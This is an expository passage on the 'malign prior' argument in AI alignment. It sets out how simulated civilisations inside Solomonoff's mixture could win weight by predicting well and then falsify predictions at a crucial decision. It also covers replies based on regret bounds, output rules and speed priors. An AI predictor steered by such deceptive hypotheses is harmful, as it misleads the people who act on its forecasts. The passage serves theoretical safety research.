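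The agent can sometimes arrive at a figure like 0.4 by running the theory itself on small cases and comparing the results with the summary, or by knowing how the summary was derived. Chemists derived many of their approximate methods from quantum mechanics, so when those methods correctly predict the shape of benzene, the success also supports quantum mechanics, even though nobody has solved the exact equations. As with Mercury's orbit and general relativity, the agent is still learning what its theory implies after the data have arrived.

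Treating H2's outputs as coin flips is right in some cases. If H2 were a pseudorandom generator with a known seed, too slow to run, its output should contain no pattern that H1 could exploit, so H1's success would be strong evidence against H2. Alternatively, the agent could use its own overall forecast in place of H2's missing predictions, as Kusum's predictor does. H2's probability would then stay at 0.7 whatever happened. This prevents the agent from wrongly rejecting a true theory, but also from rejecting a false one that nobody can run.

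### Manipulators in the universal mixture

Simulation hypotheses are a hard test for any rule about costly theories. According to such a hypothesis, the agent's observations come from a computation inside another world, and nobody in the agent's position could run that world. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that hypotheses of this kind might dominate Solomonoff's mixture and make its predictions "malign". *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on LessWrong, lists variations and replies from 2018 onwards. The argument runs as follows:

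1. The mixture includes short programs that simulate whole universes with simple laws. Since running time doesn't reduce their weight, they can run long enough for intelligent life to develop.
2. The inhabitants of one of these universes discover that a short program could generate their world. They realise that somebody elsewhere may be using a mixture in which that program is a hypothesis.
3. They look for places where people use such a mixture to make important decisions, and work out what data those people have.
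4. They reproduce the data in some part of their own world from which a simple rule might read the program's output.
5. The program therefore predicts well and keeps its weight. At a crucial decision, the inhabitants change the output to get the result they want.

The program needs no instructions for deceiving anyone, because its inhabitants decide to do that themselves. So the plan in the last step adds nothing to the program's length.

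The manipulators' program competes with the correct one, which simulates our universe and reads the bits from the agent's camera. The correct program has to specify which camera, which may take many bits. Suppose, for illustration, that the laws of each universe take 500 bits and that picking out the camera takes another 300. The manipulators' program needs 150 bits to pick out a place that they can control. If they then choose at random among a quadrillion data streams worth manipulating, specifying their choice takes about 50 more bits. Their program totals 700 bits against 800, so it gets 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight. The argument depends entirely on whether the true figures are anything like these. In Christiano's argument, the manipulators' program is shorter because they can ignore all the streams that nobody uses for important decisions.

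The manipulators needn't care much about the project. In his reply to *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano observes that a civilisation could decide to attempt it with a probability of only 1 per cent. That lowers its weight by just 7 bits.

Ordinary physics is an excellent summary of what the manipulators' program implies up to the crucial moment, so each success of physics supports both hypotheses equally. The evidence therefore doesn't change the agent's prior odds between them.

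### Limits on what the manipulators can do

The regret guarantee for mixtures limits the damage from false predictions. If the honest program has a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, the mixture's total loss can exceed that program's by at most 800 bits. A prediction that gives the true outcome a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits to the loss, so the mixture can make at most about 80 of them.

But a few errors are enough if they can't be corrected in time. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who use an inductor to predict what somebody will write after a year of thinking in a sealed room. If they act on the prediction immediately and it is wrong, they won't find out until a year later.

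A different objection is that the manipulators can't know how to send a message. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* considers a machine that does its calculations on work tapes and prints its results on a separate output tape that it never reads. The inhabitants live on the work tapes, so they can't learn the output rule from anything they observe. If there are 80 instructions and each prints 0, 1 or nothing, there are 3⁸⁰ possible rules, about 1.5 × 10³⁸, and the inhabitants can only guess which one applies. Guessing correctly takes about 127 bits, as many as writing the rule into the program directly. The inhabitants also have a reason not to interfere with the output. If somebody is running their world because its output has been accurate, false output could end the simulation.

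Christiano replies that none of those simple rules would read off the bits from one particular camera either, so the honest program needs a much longer rule. The comparison depends on whether more of the possible rules pick out an ordinary camera or something an advanced civilisation can control. Such a civilisation could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, produce the most energetic events in its universe or build a quadrillion cameras, and could do many of these at once. As for ending the simulation, he has in mind programs that print nothing until the inhabitants act. Neither side has calculated the proportions, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

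### Whether a time penalty removes them

The manipulators' program has to simulate the development of life, a long period of research and the study of other universes before it produces a useful bit. A speed prior penalises all of this computation. If a simulation takes 10¹²⁰ steps, a penalty of one bit per doubling comes to about 400 bits. But the exact simulation of our own universe incurs a similar penalty. If the manipulators' program takes 2⁵⁰ times as many steps as that simulation, its 100-bit lead only shrinks to 50 bits. The speed prior most favours fast approximations to physics, which simulate neither universe in full. Some participants in the debate think that even fast programs could contain agents with aims of their own, and the question remains open.

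*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, uses speed as an objection to the argument. Solomonoff's mixture is not computable, so the inhabitants of a computable world can't simulate anybody who uses it. They can only study people who use some practical substitute. Anyone designing a practical method would favour fast programs, and the manipulators' world is slow to run, so it would have little weight in that method. The manipulators can therefore affect only the ideal mixture, whose use they can't predict.

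The manipulators also face a timing problem. To see how their output will influence somebody, they must simulate that person's world. That world contains many irrelevant stars and galaxies, as well as a mixture that in turn simulates the manipulators' world. Each level runs more slowly than the one above, so by the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment is already in their own past.

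One reply in the same discussion is that people often influence a process without simulating it. An expert who is one of ten advisers to a government can guess which signs of competence will impress officials without building a copy of the government. A chess program can play well even if it treats its opponent's moves a few turns ahead as random. nostalgebraist answers that small approximations sometimes change the whole character of a problem. For example, a fluid with almost no viscosity still forms a thin layer around a wing, and a theory that sets the viscosity to zero omits that layer and gets the forces on the wing wrong. Errors might build up in a similar way when one approximate predictor contains another.

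Kosoy has a more basic objection to relying on a time penalty. A bounded agent can take the manipulators' world seriously without running it. It could develop a general theory of which simple universes produce civilisations, what those civilisations tend to want and which other worlds they would simulate. Such a theory would give only rough probabilities, but it might take little computation. As with H2, the agent would be estimating the predictions of a hypothesis it can't run, and its estimate would be better grounded than a guess of one half. On her account, the danger arises for any agent that prefers simple explanations, reasons well enough and states its hypotheses in terms of its own observations. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also treats Solomonoff induction as inessential to the problem.

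Critics find this a strange use of limited computation. An agent could probably do better by learning directly what other agents know about the world than by reasoning about how those agents reason about it. Critics also doubt that anyone could become nearly certain of so speculative a theory. Wyeth (2025) gives the argument some credence because Solomonoff's mixture doesn't account for the fact that whatever computes a prediction is itself part of the world, but he has many reservations.

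To fix this, Kosoy proposes that hypotheses describe the world as a whole instead of the agent's inputs. The honest hypothesis then no longer needs hundreds of bits to identify a camera, and the manipulators lose most of their advantage. Simulation hypotheses would remain possible. Kosoy asks what an agent should think if one of them explained the exact value of a physical constant that nobody could otherwise explain. The agent would then have ordinary evidence for the simulators, and its inability to run their world would be no reason to ignore that evidence.
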